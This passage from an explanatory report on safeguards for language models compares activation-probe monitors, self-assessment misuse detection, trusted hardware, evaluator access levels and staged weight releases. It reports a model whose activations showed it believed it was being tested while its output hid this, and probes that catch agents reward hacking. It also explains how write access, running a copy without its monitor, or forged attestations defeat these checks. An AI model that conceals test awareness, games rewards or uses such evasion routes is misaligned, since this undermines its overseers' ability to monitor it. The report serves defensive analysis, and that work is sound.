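| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed over several turns | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
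| Probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Probe, highest average over a short window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging over a short window solved most of the problem with long prompts and used less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's compute. However, Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and they recommend using a probe together with a language model.

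Other monitors turn activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the rebuilt vector less accurate, so training pushes the first copy to include the information the second needs. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

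According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. OpenAI, too, has extended its activation classifiers beyond customers' requests. According to SecurityWeek, they now check every token that models produce in the company's research infrastructure, and automated investigators examine anything unusual.

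All these monitors rely on nobody else being able to write to the activations. A linear probe depends on a single number, $w \cdot h$, which someone with write access could change in the same way as the refusal component. A steering service can partly avoid this by placing its probe in layers before the one where it adds the customer's vector. Activations in those layers depend only on the text, so the probe's input is the same as it would be for that text without steering. But Cunningham and colleagues found that probes do worse with fewer layers, so the provider would lose some accuracy.

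Someone who runs a downloaded or stolen copy of the model can leave the monitor out, so they do not need to deceive it. The probe's parameters are separate from the model's weights, and the model computes the same answers whether or not a program reads its activations. If the developer includes a monitor in the software published with the model, the holder can use other software. Training the model itself to act on the monitor's signal would make the monitor another safeguard in the weights, which tampering could remove.

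### Vetting users and logging their work

Vetting and logging do little to prevent a single harmful answer, but they let the provider find the person responsible and close the account. It is hard to decide which of millions of conversations to examine. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system prompts it to rate the conversation, name the type of harm and give a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the KV cache.

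On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 mistaken flags per million harmless conversations, which is acceptable for choosing what to review but far too high for automatic refusal. The method reportedly revealed large-scale misuse that other checks had missed.

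Having a model rate its own conversations is less suitable for a service that sells steering or fine-tuning, because the customer has altered the model and the cache it reuses contains the altered activations. The provider would do better to have an unmodified model read the text and rate it.

Logs also need protection from the people whose actions they record. An operator can delete records that it alone controls, so a log of administrators' actions is much more useful if another team or company keeps it. A third party who steals a vetted customer's password will look like that customer until their behaviour reveals the theft.

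### Trusted hardware and attestation

Trusted hardware is the only one of the six controls aimed mainly at the operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it ran. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the code with the version it expects before sending the prompt.

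Attestation identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe. An inference engine that accepts steering vectors will still pass attestation if it is the expected version. Customers therefore benefit only if they, or someone they trust, have inspected the code. The protected area must also include everything sensitive, but some services keep the KV cache outside it.

Two attacks from autumn 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an Ethereum research forum, describes the first, WireTap, which affected an older Intel technology. Researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain a signing key in under 45 minutes and could then forge attestations.

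The second, TEE.fail, extended this to current Intel and AMD server processors. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys by observing the traffic between processor and memory. With the stolen keys, an operator could also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics chips and run a model unprotected while the customer's software receives a valid attestation. According to Schneier's post, the attacker must already control the core of the operating system.

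A remote customer cannot meet these conditions, but an operator or its staff can. Trusted hardware therefore protects activations from network intruders and from administrators who never enter the building. It offers much less protection against a company that owns the machines and intends to cheat. WireTap recommends that networks restrict who can join as a trusted participant, and this restriction is a serious problem for projects that run models on volunteers' computers.

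Weights are at risk in the same way. A developer can send an encrypted model to another company's servers and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. An operator who forged an attestation would get the key and, with it, a permanent copy of the model. WireTap demonstrated an equivalent attack on a blockchain test network, where a machine with a forged attestation received the network's master secret.

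Estimates of how much protected mode slows models vary widely. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H200 chip produced 35% to 63% fewer tokens per second in protected mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure.

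Much of the difference depends on how busy the chip is. Data entering or leaving the protected area needs extra copying, which adds a roughly fixed time $c$ to each step of computing time $t$. The share of speed lost is then

$$\frac{c}{t + c}$$

If $c$ is 3 milliseconds, a small job with steps of 5 milliseconds loses 37.5% of its speed, while a large batch with steps of 150 milliseconds loses 2%. Using several chips slows the work further, because the system has to encrypt the traffic between them. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX (2026)* found a fairly stable loss of speed on a single chip, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode. An operator therefore has to test its own workload to find out how much protection will slow it down.

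### Access for outside evaluators

Closing every interface would also shut out the people who check whether a model is safe. An evaluator limited to prompts would have missed most of the suppressed knowledge that Che and colleagues recovered by tampering. Read access can also reveal things that text does not. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated a belief that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. An evaluator who sees only good answers cannot tell whether the model would behave as well outside a test.

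Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including the one before. They relate the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers who sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Standard in the EU code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|
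| AL1 | Text, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, and filters switched on or off | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the filters' responses | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and full access to the filters | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

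Evaluators see activations only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the code, so on their reading a developer may be able to comply without giving anyone access to activations. However, the code calls for evaluators to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, which Charnock and colleagues think may require fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Evaluators also often had little time, with a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

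The risks of wider access are real. An evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, leak a way around the filters, or carry one company's methods to another. With activations and gradients, an evaluator might also reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues propose conditions that other industries already use:

- The model stays on the developer's servers, and evaluators work through an interface or on site.
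- Accounts are temporary and open only what each person's task requires.
- A log records who connected and what they did.
- Contracts cover confidentiality and the rules of the test.

They also suggest secure enclaves, a form of TEE, but think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

Read-only access would be a sensible intermediate step. It is enough for probes and tools that describe activations in words, and it does not let evaluators remove the model's refusals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, presents probes that detect when an agent is cheating to get a higher score. But read-only access would not allow the tampering tests that exposed the suppressed knowledge, so evaluators of the most capable models also need write or fine-tuning access, under stricter conditions.

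Some developers may go further than the code seems to require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. More access will not settle every question, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

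### Releasing weights in stages and policing modified copies

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still use all these controls beforehand. In a staged release, it first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights weeks or months later. In the meantime, it can watch for misuse, correct mistakes and let outsiders test the model. Software companies can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an unrestricted copy.

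The delay is most useful if the developer is willing to change its plans. It could set a limit in advance on how much dangerous ability brief fine-tuning may bring out, and withhold the weights if the tuned version exceeds it. The weights also need strong protection during the delay, because a theft in the first week would end the staged release before any of the planned tests were done.

After a model is published, the remaining control is over its distribution. Hugging Face's current rule depends on what a model is designed for, and a rule based on how it behaves would be clearer. The platform could send the same harmful requests to a modified model and its original, and restrict the modified one if it answers many more. There are thousands of modified models, so testing would have to start with the most capable or most downloaded. The platform would also need an exception for researchers,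 perhaps through vetted accounts like those Goodfire offered for its removed features.

Such a rule would not stop anyone able to abliterate the original themselves, but it would cost little and could reduce casual misuse.
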